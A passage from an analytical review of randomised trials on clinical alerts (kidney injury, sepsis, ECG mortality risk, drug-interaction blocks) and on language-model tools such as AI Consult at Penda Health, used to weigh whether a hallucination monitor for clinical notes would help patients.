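The typical effect of 5.8 points is an average over all patients, including the 39% who would have received the care without an alert. If the whole gain came from the other 61%, their chance of receiving it rose by nearly 10 points. The message example assumed that a flag raises the chance of correction by 60 points. With a rise of 10 points and the other values unchanged, the break-even precision would be about 60% instead of 11%, and neither of the two imaginary clinics should buy the monitor. A hallucination flag could well have a larger effect, since a warning about an overdose is harder to postpone than a reminder to vaccinate, but 60 points would be near the top of what any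 of these trials achieved.

### An alert that was nearly always right

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. It causes no symptoms at first, but it raises blood levels of creatinine, a waste product. About 15% of hospital patients develop it, and fewer than half of them have it recorded in their charts. Since a computer can detect it from routine blood tests, many hospitals introduced alerts, assuming that doctors who knew about the problem would treat it better.

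Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested that assumption on 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. For a random half of the patients, a pop-up appeared whenever someone authorized to write orders opened the chart. From the pop-up, that person could add acute kidney injury to the patient's problem list or open a menu of blood tests, urine tests and kidney scans. The alert contained no advice specific to the patient. For the other half, the software recorded when the alert would have appeared but showed nothing.

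Laboratory errors had wrongly identified only 11 of the 6,030 patients as having kidney injury, so the alert had a precision of 99.8%. No hallucination detector described so far is nearly as precise. This alert should have worked if precise detection were enough.

| | Alert | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury recorded in the chart | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| Intravenous fluid drip ordered within 24 hours | 38.4% | 34.8% |
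| Urine test within 24 hours | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Kidney specialist consulted within 14 days | 23.8% | 23.9% |
| Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Death within 14 days, four teaching hospitals | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| Death within 14 days, two non-teaching hospitals | 15.6% | 8.6% |

Doctors noticed the alerts, since they recorded the diagnosis more often and ordered slightly more fluids and tests. The patients did no better. (The death rates for teaching hospitals are calculated from the published totals.)

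At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients with alerts died, compared with 33 of 386 without. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003), and it shrank but did not disappear when Wilson and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were. The death rate in the usual-care group also matched the 8.6% that the same hospitals had recorded before the trial, so the difference was not due to unusually few deaths in that group.

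There are also reasons to doubt that the alert caused the deaths. The researchers had planned to compare hospitals, but they grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing that the results differed. Across all six hospitals, 8.9% of patients died both with and without the alert. The researchers also checked whether extra fluids, drugs, specialist consultations or the burden of other alerts explained the deaths, and none of them did. The alerts may have distracted doctors from more urgent problems or led them to do something unnecessary, but that is speculation.

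Wilson and colleagues seem right to describe the finding as a hypothesis for further research, but it still undermines the assumption that an accurate alert can do no harm. The ethics boards had let the trial go ahead without patients' consent partly because they thought the alert posed minimal risk.

The alert may have been less effective because it went to a median of seven clinicians per patient, none of whom was assigned to respond. Facebook's bug finder sent each comment to the developer who wrote the code. The trial did not test whether sending the alert to one person would have worked better.

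### Adding advice to the alert

The alert did not tell doctors what to do. Later trials tested, in increasingly expensive ways, whether adding that guidance would help.

The easiest way to help doctors act on an alert is to name a drug they should reconsider. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested this for patients with kidney injury who were taking potentially harmful drugs. Doctors stopped the drug in 61.1% of cases with an alert and 55.9% without. Kidney injury got worse, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 23.1% of cases with an alert and 25.3% without (p = 0.09).

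The result looks promising, but the drop in bad outcomes is suspiciously large for such a small change in prescribing. The alert led doctors to stop a drug in about 5 more patients per 100. If those patients had the same 25% risk as the rest, and stopping the drug removed that risk completely, bad outcomes would fall by only 1.3 percentage points, but they fell by 2.2. Either the alert also improved care in other ways, or part of the difference is luck.

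*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a trial with 2,208 adults in Nanjing, combined the alert with a care bundle, a standard set of measures for every patient with the condition. Doctors changed their care, but patients' outcomes did not improve.

The most informative trial added specialists. *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Aklilu, Menez and colleagues, October 2024) describes a "kidney action team" of one physician and one pharmacist. When the software detected kidney injury, the team studied the chart and wrote recommendations for that patient within an hour, covering tests, fluids, potassium, blood acidity and drugs. The trial included 4,003 patients at seven hospitals.

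The team wrote its advice first, and the researchers then decided at random whether to deliver it. This let them count how many of the undelivered recommendations doctors carried out on their own. The design measures r₁ and r₀ directly, which hardly anyone has done for flags on AI output.

| | Advice delivered | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations carried out within 24 hours | 33.8% | 24.3% |
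| Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days | 19.8% | 18.4% |

Tailored advice from specialists raised the chance of action by only 9.5 percentage points. Two thirds of the recommendations were not carried out within a day, and a quarter would have been carried out anyway. The difference in outcomes could easily be due to chance. Its confidence interval runs from a reduction of 1.1 points to an increase of 3.8, so a large benefit is very unlikely.

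The trial doesn't show whether the advice failed because doctors ignored it or because it was not worth following. Delivering it led to about one extra action for every three patients (roughly 700 in about 2,000 patients), and some of those were only tests. With so few extra actions, even excellent advice might not have produced a visible improvement. Either way, a hospital cannot assume that adding a recommendation to an alert will make the alert help patients.

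In *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026) went further by sending a kidney specialist in person. At the University of Chicago's hospital, a machine-learning model estimated each patient's risk of serious kidney injury before blood tests showed any. The researchers enrolled 180 patients with raised scores. The specialist visited half of them, spoke to the medical team within six hours and left a structured note.

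The visits did not reduce kidney injury, which developed in 42% of the patients who had them and 36% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. The medical teams were also less likely to follow advice from the early visits than advice from ordinary consultations. That makes sense, because an early warning gives doctors less reason to act, even though it gives them more time. Ordinary consultations in this trial took place only once the kidneys were already failing, often because the team had asked for help.

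The trial was too small to detect anything but a large benefit. The researchers also chose a low threshold to enroll enough patients. Only 16% of those patients developed the serious kidney injury that the model was built to predict, so in most cases there was little to prevent.

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a meta-analysis, also found that alerts are unlikely to reduce deaths by even 10%. Weak evidence suggests that they may slow the progression of kidney injury. More patients received dialysis where alerts were in use. The Nanjing researchers point out that 7 of 10 earlier non-randomised studies had reported better outcomes for patients, while the randomised trials found less benefit and occasional signs of harm. Care often improves over the years for other reasons, and before-and-after comparisons include all of that improvement in the alert's measured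 effect.

### Screening for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors have an established treatment, mainly antibiotics and fluids, and delay makes it less likely to work. Alerts should therefore be more likely to help with sepsis than with most other conditions.

The SCREEN trial, led by Yaseen Arabi, tested an alert on the wards of five hospitals in Saudi Arabia between 2019 and 2021. The software alerted both the nurse and the physician when a patient showed at least two of three signs within 12 hours (fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion). According to NEJM Journal Watch, the hospitals had trained staff in how to respond and expected them to acknowledge and document the alert.

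In this stepped-wedge trial, all the wards started with a silent version of the alert. Every two or three months, another group of wards switched to the visible version, in random order, until every ward had it. This design lets a hospital test software while introducing it everywhere, but the patients with visible alerts are mostly from later months than the patients without them.

Critical Care Reviews reports results for 60,055 patients. On wards with visible alerts, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% on wards with silent alerts. After adjustment for the time period and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

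The benefit appears only after adjustment, but it may still be real. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* explains that the researchers had to adjust because the patients changed during the trial. Among later patients, 11.8% had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of earlier ones, and more had weakened immune systems. For the adjusted result to be right, about 3.7% of the patients with alerts would have died without them. This is plausible for a sicker group, but it depends on a statistical model having separated the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic.

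The changes in treatment also look small for such a large effect. The published estimate is one death avoided for every 206 patients screened, or about 140 deaths in the trial. Among patients who triggered an alert, 14.4% got an order for fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, compared with 6.8% when they could not, or about 330 extra patients with early fluids. If the alerts saved lives mainly through early fluids, they would have prevented one death for every two or three extra patients treated, which is hard to believe. Staff also gave more antibiotics and took more blood cultures. *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality* suggests that alerts may have helped by getting nurses and doctors to talk to each other, which hospital records wouldn't capture. The other possibility is that imperfect statistical adjustment made the effect look larger than it was.

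Some outcomes were worse with the alert. More patients began treatment to replace kidney function (4.5% against 3.6%), and more caught *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics (0.6% against 0.5%). Emergency calls for resuscitation rose from 0.6% to 1.0% of patients, though this may not mean more cardiac arrests. But after adjustment, fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure or picked up resistant bacteria.

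Other sepsis trials give only weak support for alerts. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled seven randomised trials that came before SCREEN, with 3,409 patients. The odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, almost the same as in SCREEN, but the confidence interval ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. Patients got antibiotics only about five minutes sooner. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarises another stepped-wedge trial, in which an alert for septic shock had no effect on the share of patients treated early (39.0% in one group and 38.9% in the other).

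A more favourable result for an AI sepsis alert comes from a non-randomised comparison. Patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours were 18.7% less likely to die than those whose alerts took longer to confirm. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* explains why this is weak evidence of the alert's effect. Staff may respond faster when a patient is obviously infected or more nurses are on shift, and both affect survival. A hospital would have the same problem if it compared errors its doctors corrected promptly with errors they left alone.

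### A risk of death read from an electrocardiogram

In 2024, Lin and colleagues published a randomised trial from Taiwan that provides the clearest evidence of an alert saving lives. An AI model read patients' electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and estimated each patient's risk of dying. If the risk was high, the software warned the physician. The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients.

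Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. The alert reduced the risk of death by about 17%, which means it prevented one death for roughly every 140 patients. The confidence interval runs from a 1% to a 30% reduction, so it only just excludes no effect. The benefit was mainly among patients whose electrocardiograms the model rated as high-risk, as one would expect if the alert was responsible.

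This alert gave the doctor an assessment that the patient might die, but it didn't name a disease or a treatment. Later analyses suggest that doctors responded by giving high-risk patients more intensive care, and that fewer of these patients died of heart problems (0.2% against 2.4%). The drop is too large to take literally, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. Still, an experienced doctor who receives a credible warning can sometimes work out how to respond.

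### Sending alerts to a nurse first

Kaiser Permanente, a large American healthcare provider, uses software called the Advance Alert Monitor to estimate every hour how likely each patient on an ordinary ward is to deteriorate within the next 12 hours. Nurses in a remote office review the charts of patients with high scores before anyone on the ward is alerted. If the nurses are concerned, they call a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who examines the patient and works out a plan with the physician.

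In 2020, Gabriel Escobar and colleagues reported on the introduction of an alert system at 19 hospitals in Northern California. They compared patients whose scores crossed the alert threshold at hospitals using the system with similar patients at hospitals that did not have it yet. After adjustment, patients at hospitals with the system were 16% less likely to die within 30 days (confidence interval 10% to 22%).

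This arrangement addresses several problems that flags can have. A false alert takes up a few minutes of a remote nurse's time and never reaches the ward, so the doctors there don't get used to ignoring alerts. Each alert also goes to somebody whose job is to deal with it. But the study did not randomise the hospitals, and the kidney studies show how often randomised trials fail to confirm results of this kind. Even if the benefit is real, the study cannot show how much of it came from the software and how much from adding experienced nurses.

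A smaller study offers some support for the staffing explanation. At one hospital system, a high deterioration score triggered a short meeting between the nurse and the physician. The researchers compared patients with scores just above and just below the threshold, because the two groups should be almost equally ill. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, patients just above the threshold were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need an escalation of care. This design gives stronger evidence than an ordinary before-and-after comparison, but the result applies only to patients near the threshold and measures the combined effect of the alert and the meeting.

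### Blocking the order

If staff don't act on an alert, a hospital can make it almost impossible to ignore. Brian Strom and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in 2010. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can strengthen its effect enough to cause dangerous bleeding. When a clinician in the intervention group tried to order one drug for a patient on the other, the software blocked the order, with very few exceptions. Clinicians in the control group could order both, and pharmacists intervened as usual.

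Success meant that the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2% of the alerts in the intervention group (111 of 194) and in 13.5% of the comparable cases in the control group (20 of 148). The gain of 44 percentage points is more than four times the kidney action team's.

But the block delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately, and the trial ended early because of these delays. Compared with ordinary care, the block changed about 85 orders, or roughly 21 for every important delay. It is worthwhile only if changing 21 such orders prevents more harm than one delayed treatment causes, which may well not be the case, since most patients who take both drugs don't have a serious bleed.

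In these cases, the alert correctly detected that the patient was about to get both drugs, but it could not determine whether the combination was still the best choice. A hallucination monitor that blocks a note until the physician changes the flagged sentence could fail in the same way, so physicians need a quick way to override the block when they know the sentence is right.

### Why some alerts helped

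| What the software detected | Who received the alert | Was an effective response known and staffed? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury (Wilson, 2021) | Everyone who could write orders | No proven treatment, and nobody assigned | No change overall, more deaths at two hospitals |
| Kidney injury and a possibly harmful drug (Wilson, 2023) | The patient's clinicians | Stop the drug, with no extra staff | Slightly more drugs stopped, no clear benefit |
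| Kidney injury (Aklilu) | Two specialists, who advised the clinicians | Staffed, but the benefit of the advice is unproven | No benefit |
| Risk of kidney injury (Churpek) | Researchers, who sent a specialist | Staffed, but the benefit of the advice is unproven | No benefit |
| Possible sepsis (SCREEN) | Nurse and physician | Antibiotics and fluids, with trained ward staff | Fewer deaths, but only after adjustment |
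| High risk of death (Lin) | Physician | No set response, though doctors gave more intensive care | Fewer deaths |
| Risk of deterioration (Escobar) | Remote nurses | Examination by a rapid-response nurse | Fewer deaths, in a non-randomised study |
| Dangerous drug combination (Strom) | Prescriber | Choose another drug, with no extra staff | Far fewer orders, four harmful delays |

These trials do not fit well with Kawamoto and colleagues' explanation that alerts work when they recommend an action. The kidney action team gave detailed recommendations, but its patients did no better. Fewer patients died with the electrocardiogram alert, even though it recommended nothing specific. Kwan and colleagues' comparison of 98 systems that gave recommendations with 24 that didn't also doesn't support the explanation, although it could have missed a difference of about four points in either direction.

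Staffing cannot be the whole explanation either. Escobar's nurses may have made the difference in California, but specialists were also available in both kidney trials that found no benefit. The type of help may matter, since Aklilu's team left a note in the chart, whereas the rapid-response nurse went to see the patient. But Churpek's specialists also saw patients in person, and that did not help.

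The best explanation for these results is that an alert helps when doctors can treat the problem effectively. Doctors can treat sepsis and many heart problems, but they have no proven way to stop most kidney injury once it has begun. This explanation is still a conjecture, because no trial has held the alert constant and varied the treatment, and the conditions differ in many other ways, including how fast they kill. The septic shock alert is evidence against this explanation, since it had no effect even though the treatment is well known. Study design could also account for some of the pattern, since two of the three results with fewer deaths depend on statistical adjustment.

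In the randomised trials, most alerts changed what staff did by a few percentage points. Even a nearly perfect detector does nothing for patients if those changes don't help them. Kwan and colleagues expected AI to have the same limit, because the effect of an alert from a better model still depends on how clinicians respond.

A flag on the valve sentence is easier to act on than a kidney alert, because the physician knows to open the ultrasound report and correct the word. It is therefore reasonable to expect more corrections than the kidney action team got, though not every correction will change the patient's care.

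## What trials of language models that check clinicians' work show

Each hospital alert in the trials above detected one kind of problem, such as failing kidneys. A language model can check a clinician's whole note and explain what seems wrong. The best-studied tool of this kind is AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check notes at Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree.

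AI Consult runs each time an officer completes part of the electronic record, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the drugs. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that the officer can open or ignore, or a red pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. Yellow and red alerts come with a reason and a recommendation. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whose blood test showed anaemia, although the officer had recorded only tonsillitis. After reading the alert, the officer added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses. The decision is always the officer's, so she could also have left the record unchanged.

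AI Consult is a more favourable case than a detector that only flags AI output. It checks people's work and gives advice, so the officer doesn't have to find the right answer alone. She can often ask another question or repeat an examination because the patient is still with her.

### Getting clinicians to respond

In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other clinicians, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared the two groups across 39,849 visits. The researchers work for Penda and OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the study.

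At first the alerts made little difference. In both groups, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, even though only one group could see the alerts. Some clinicians filled in the record after the patient had gone to collect the drugs, so the advice came too late. The software was also slow, and red alerts didn't always appear. During these weeks an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. AI Consult had generated several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

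Penda sped up the software and removed alerts that made no sense locally, such as those about missing blood pressure readings for children. From March, managers and respected colleagues explained the alerts and coached clinicians who ignored them. Penda also told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits that ended in red fell to 20% for clinicians with alerts and stayed at about 40% for the others.

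These figures allow a rough estimate of r₁ and r₀, assuming no visit turned red later. Near the end of the study, about 35% of visits with visible alerts started in red and 20% ended in red, so clinicians resolved about 43% of the problems. With silent alerts, 45% to 50% started in red and 40% ended in red, so clinicians resolved about 16% unprompted. The gap of 27 percentage points is nearly three times what the kidney action team achieved, but less than half of the 60 points assumed in the message example. Using 27 points in that example would raise the break-even precision from 11% to 24%. The 27 points may be an overestimate, because a problem counts as resolved when GPT-4o no longer raises a red alert, and sometimes typing in a missing detail is enough.

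Coaching probably helped, but the study can't show how much, because Penda improved the software at about the same time and didn't randomise who got the coaching. Coaching also didn't work on everyone. The tenth of clinicians who left the most red alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end.

### Fewer errors in the notes

To measure the quality of care, 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing about the tool. The table covers the period after coaching began. The error rates are calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

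| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

Before the coaching, the reductions were only 6% for diagnosis and 4% for treatment, and either could have been due to chance.

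More than half of the visits contained a treatment error, which is surprising. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* warns that the unusually high error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the benefit. The physicians also often disagreed. When two rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error had a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But random disagreement usually makes a real difference look smaller, so it can't explain the result.

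A bigger concern is that the physicians saw only the notes. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490, and some of the "errors" in the other group may have been things clinicians did but didn't write down.

Physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits. The rate was 68% in visits that ended in red for treatment, 54% in those that ended in yellow and 34% in those that ended in green. The colour therefore gave some indication of whether the treatment was right, but a clinician who relied on green would have been wrong about a third of the time. For the choice of tests, the colour was unrelated to the error rate.

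Visits also took longer with AI Consult, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes without it. At that rate, clinicians spent about 48 extra minutes for each treatment error they avoided, although they also avoided other kinds of error in that time.

### A randomised trial of patients' outcomes

Four days after that study ended, a mostly different group of researchers began a trial to find out whether patients did better with AI Consult (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with the tool (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. This time, nobody added incentives to follow the alerts.

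The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harm from causes such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failure. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which group each patient had been in.

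Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1 (no difference), so the trial did not show a benefit. In absolute terms, the estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Hospitalisations and deaths were rare in both groups (14 patients with the tool and 17 without).

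### How the adjusted result can favour the tool

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower. Both results can be correct because the researchers randomised officers, not patients, and the two groups ended up with very different mixes of clinics. The Pipeline clinic contributed 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it, while Zimmerman contributed 401 without it and 1,088 with it.

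Suppose patients at Zimmerman are much more likely to have a treatment failure than patients at the other clinic, and AI Consult cuts the failure rate by a quarter at both. This table uses real patient numbers but invented failure rates.

| | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 1% of 585 | 0.75% of 90 |
| Zimmerman | 4% of 401 | 3% of 1,088 |
| Both clinics together | 2.2% | 2.8% |

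The tool lowers the failure rate at each clinic, but the combined rate is higher with the tool because most patients treated with it come from the clinic where failures are common. An adjusted analysis avoids this by mainly comparing patients within the same clinic. It also accounts for some officers having more failures than others, so a few busy officers with difficult patients influence the result less.

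The adjusted ratio is therefore the better estimate, and Agweyu and colleagues used it for their main analysis. When they also adjusted for patients' age, diagnosis and similar factors, the ratio fell to 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03). The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

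### Better ratings, but little change in specific decisions

The panel also rated 2,000 of the trial's notes. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the note. If half of the treatment plans written without the tool reached a given rating, about 63% of those written with it would.

The trial found no such gain in specific decisions that it could count.

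| Decision | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever who were correctly given or refused antibiotics | 46% | 42% |
| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Of those, patients who started treatment | 24% | 17% |
| Young children assessed for malnutrition who got the diagnosis | 36% | 38% |

All of these differences could be due to chance, and some of the groups are small. Still, if treatment plans had improved as much as the ratings suggest, these differences would probably show some sign of it.

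One possible reason for the discrepancy is that AI Consult let officers copy parts of its suggestions into the record, so the panel may sometimes have been rating GPT-4o's writing. An officer who pasted in a good plan might not have carried it out, or might have done the same things without AI Consult but not recorded them.

### What happened after a red alert

The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 918 (92%) as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions unjustified.

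The panel judged whether the officer's decision to follow or not follow the advice was clinically justified, so that last figure does not mean that 72% of these patients got the wrong treatment. A diagram in the paper by Agweyu and colleagues breaks these judgments down by what the officer did.

| Officer's response to the advice | Alerts | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
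| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |

In two thirds of the unjustified decisions, the officer had followed some of the advice. If an alert recommended three things and she did the two that mattered, the panel might still have counted her decision as unjustified. The judgments don't indicate how serious the omission was. The panel also saw the model's advice, which may have led it to treat that advice as the standard.

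The 92% also doesn't measure the precision of the alerts, because advice can be safe and appropriate even if nothing is wrong, as with advice to measure a patient's blood pressure. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who uses the tool, said that about half of its recommendations help her and the others are seldom wrong. If that is typical, following only part of the advice would often be sensible. But the panel disagreed with so many of these decisions that officers probably dismissed a good deal of useful advice.

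### Comparing the advice with the patient

All of these ratings relied on written records. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), the physicians who rated the care plans had also examined the patients. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients. For each patient, the health worker wrote a care plan, read a language model's feedback on it and wrote a revised plan. The model was GPT-4, according to the data package from Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2026). A physician then examined and treated the patient without using either plan, and later rated both plans without being told which was which. Patients with relevant symptoms could also have laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, whether or not anyone had ordered them.

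In response to the feedback, the health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnoses for 41% and the tests for 33%. After 95% of the visits, they reported that the model had helped them provide better care.

The physicians saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered that by less than one percentage point. It reduced the share of plans with a missing drug by 2.5 points, from 38%, and had no effect on missed diagnoses. Tests that the physicians considered unhelpful rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

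The laboratory results were mixed too. After the feedback, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that case, the model had advised making sure the test was positive before giving malaria drugs, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drugs. The feedback also led to 27 extra anaemia tests, only one of which was positive (4%). Among patients offered the test because of their symptoms, 11% had anaemia, so the model was no better than the symptom checklist at choosing whom to test. The share of patients with the wrong treatment for these three conditions hardly changed.

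Abaluck and colleagues then gave the records of 59 patients to academic doctors who had never met them. In each case, the on-site physician had considered the original plan especially harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. The table shows how the feedback changed each group's ratings for the same patients.

| Share of plans with | Academic doctors, from records | On-site physicians |
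|---|---|---|
| Any error | 63% before, 16 points lower after | 93% before, 4 points lower after |
| Risk of short-term harm | 50% before, 13 points lower after | 91% before, 5 points lower after |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20% before, 8 points lower after | 47% before, 7 points lower after |

The academic doctors and the on-site physicians largely agreed about the change in long-term harm, though the on-site result could be due to chance. They disagreed much more about errors and short-term harm. When asked which plan was less harmful, the academic doctors clearly favoured the revised one, while the on-site physicians had no clear preference.

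Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more care. The academic doctors had more training and may have judged future risks better, but the on-site physicians had met the patients and may have had good reasons to doubt that the extra care would work. The sample is small and deliberately unusual, so it can't show who was right. But it shows that a study can reach a more favourable conclusion by asking doctors who read the records instead of those who saw the patients.

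### Telling good advice from bad

The Nigerian study also shows why the many revisions did little good. The model made 3.8 recommendations per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have taken it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. Health workers followed 37% of the helpful recommendations and 34% of the unhelpful ones, so they barely distinguished between them. For every 100 patients, they made 74 changes that brought their plans closer to the physician's and 44 that took them further away.

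These counts treat the physician as always right, and GPT-5 did the sorting. Even so, they suggest that when a flag comes with a plausible recommendation, reviewers could wrongly act on much more than the 10% of false flags assumed in the message example.

Part of the problem was that the model had only what the health worker had written down. When the researchers gave it the physician's description of the symptoms, its advice about tests improved, but the model still made more than one unhelpful recommendation per patient. A hallucination monitor has an easier task because it only has to compare a summary with the record, though it will also miss whatever nobody recorded.

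An earlier study of AI Consult suggests that clinicians are even worse at telling good advice from bad. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 uses of the first version, which gave advice only when a clinician asked for it. The model hallucinated in 3.4% of its answers. In one, it read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" instead of "fair general condition". It gave potentially harmful advice in 7.8%. That advice appeared in the final record in 58% of cases (67 of 115), whereas clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

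This comparison is probably misleading. The researchers re-examined the most serious cases, and in most of them the model had failed to correct a mistake, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's note. A clinician who then left the note unchanged would count as having adopted harmful advice, while one who did the same after good advice would count as having ignored it. Since 62% of the notes stayed the same, clinicians' tendency to leave notes unchanged could explain much of the difference.

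### Why better notes may not mean healthier patients

Penda's clinicians wrote better notes with AI Consult, but neither study proved that their patients did better. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 4.3% of those whose clinicians didn't have it reported eight days later that they were not feeling better. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of the patients didn't answer.

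The simplest explanation is that most of the errors would not have harmed anyone. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that get better on their own. Penda's figures support this. Physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of ordinary visits in the 2025 study, but only 2.0% of the ordinary patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Even if errors had caused all of these failures, only about one error in 28 would have led to a failure within two weeks.

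This also means the trial was unlikely to detect a realistic benefit. If AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 13% and failures fell in proportion, it would prevent fewer than 3 failures per 1,000 patients. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a drop of 10 per 1,000, and one of them told NPR that the trial would have needed about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The result is compatible with a benefit of fewer than 3 per 1,000 and with no benefit.

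Two weeks of follow-up may also have been too short to show a benefit. Njeri told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard a sound that led a specialist to diagnose a heart defect. Without the alert, she would have sent him home, and he might well have seemed fine two weeks later. Untreated high blood pressure can also take years to do harm, but officers with AI Consult didn't diagnose or treat it more often than officers without it, so longer follow-up would not have shown a benefit from treating it.

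Another plausible reason is that officers fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts, and nobody coached them during the trial. Many officers in the comparison group had probably also used AI Consult in the earlier study, where clinicians with the tool learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared. Both would make the tool look less effective than it is. But following more advice helps patients only if the advice is good, and in Nigeria, a health worker who followed all of it would have made 132 changes per 100 patients that took the plan further from the physician's.

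The remaining possibility is that care improved less than the notes did. The Nigerian study supports this most directly, and the lack of change in prescribing and diagnosis at Penda also supports it. Patients' reactions are not a reliable measure of care, because an unnecessary drug can leave a patient satisfied. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%).

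Rare failures and mostly harmless errors are enough to explain why the trial found no clear benefit, even if care did improve. Correcting the same number of errors could prevent more harm where patients are sicker, though none of these studies tested that. In a heart clinic, for example, a wrong valve grade is more likely to change someone's treatment than a missing detail in a note about a cold.

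## Testing a monitor before and after it goes live

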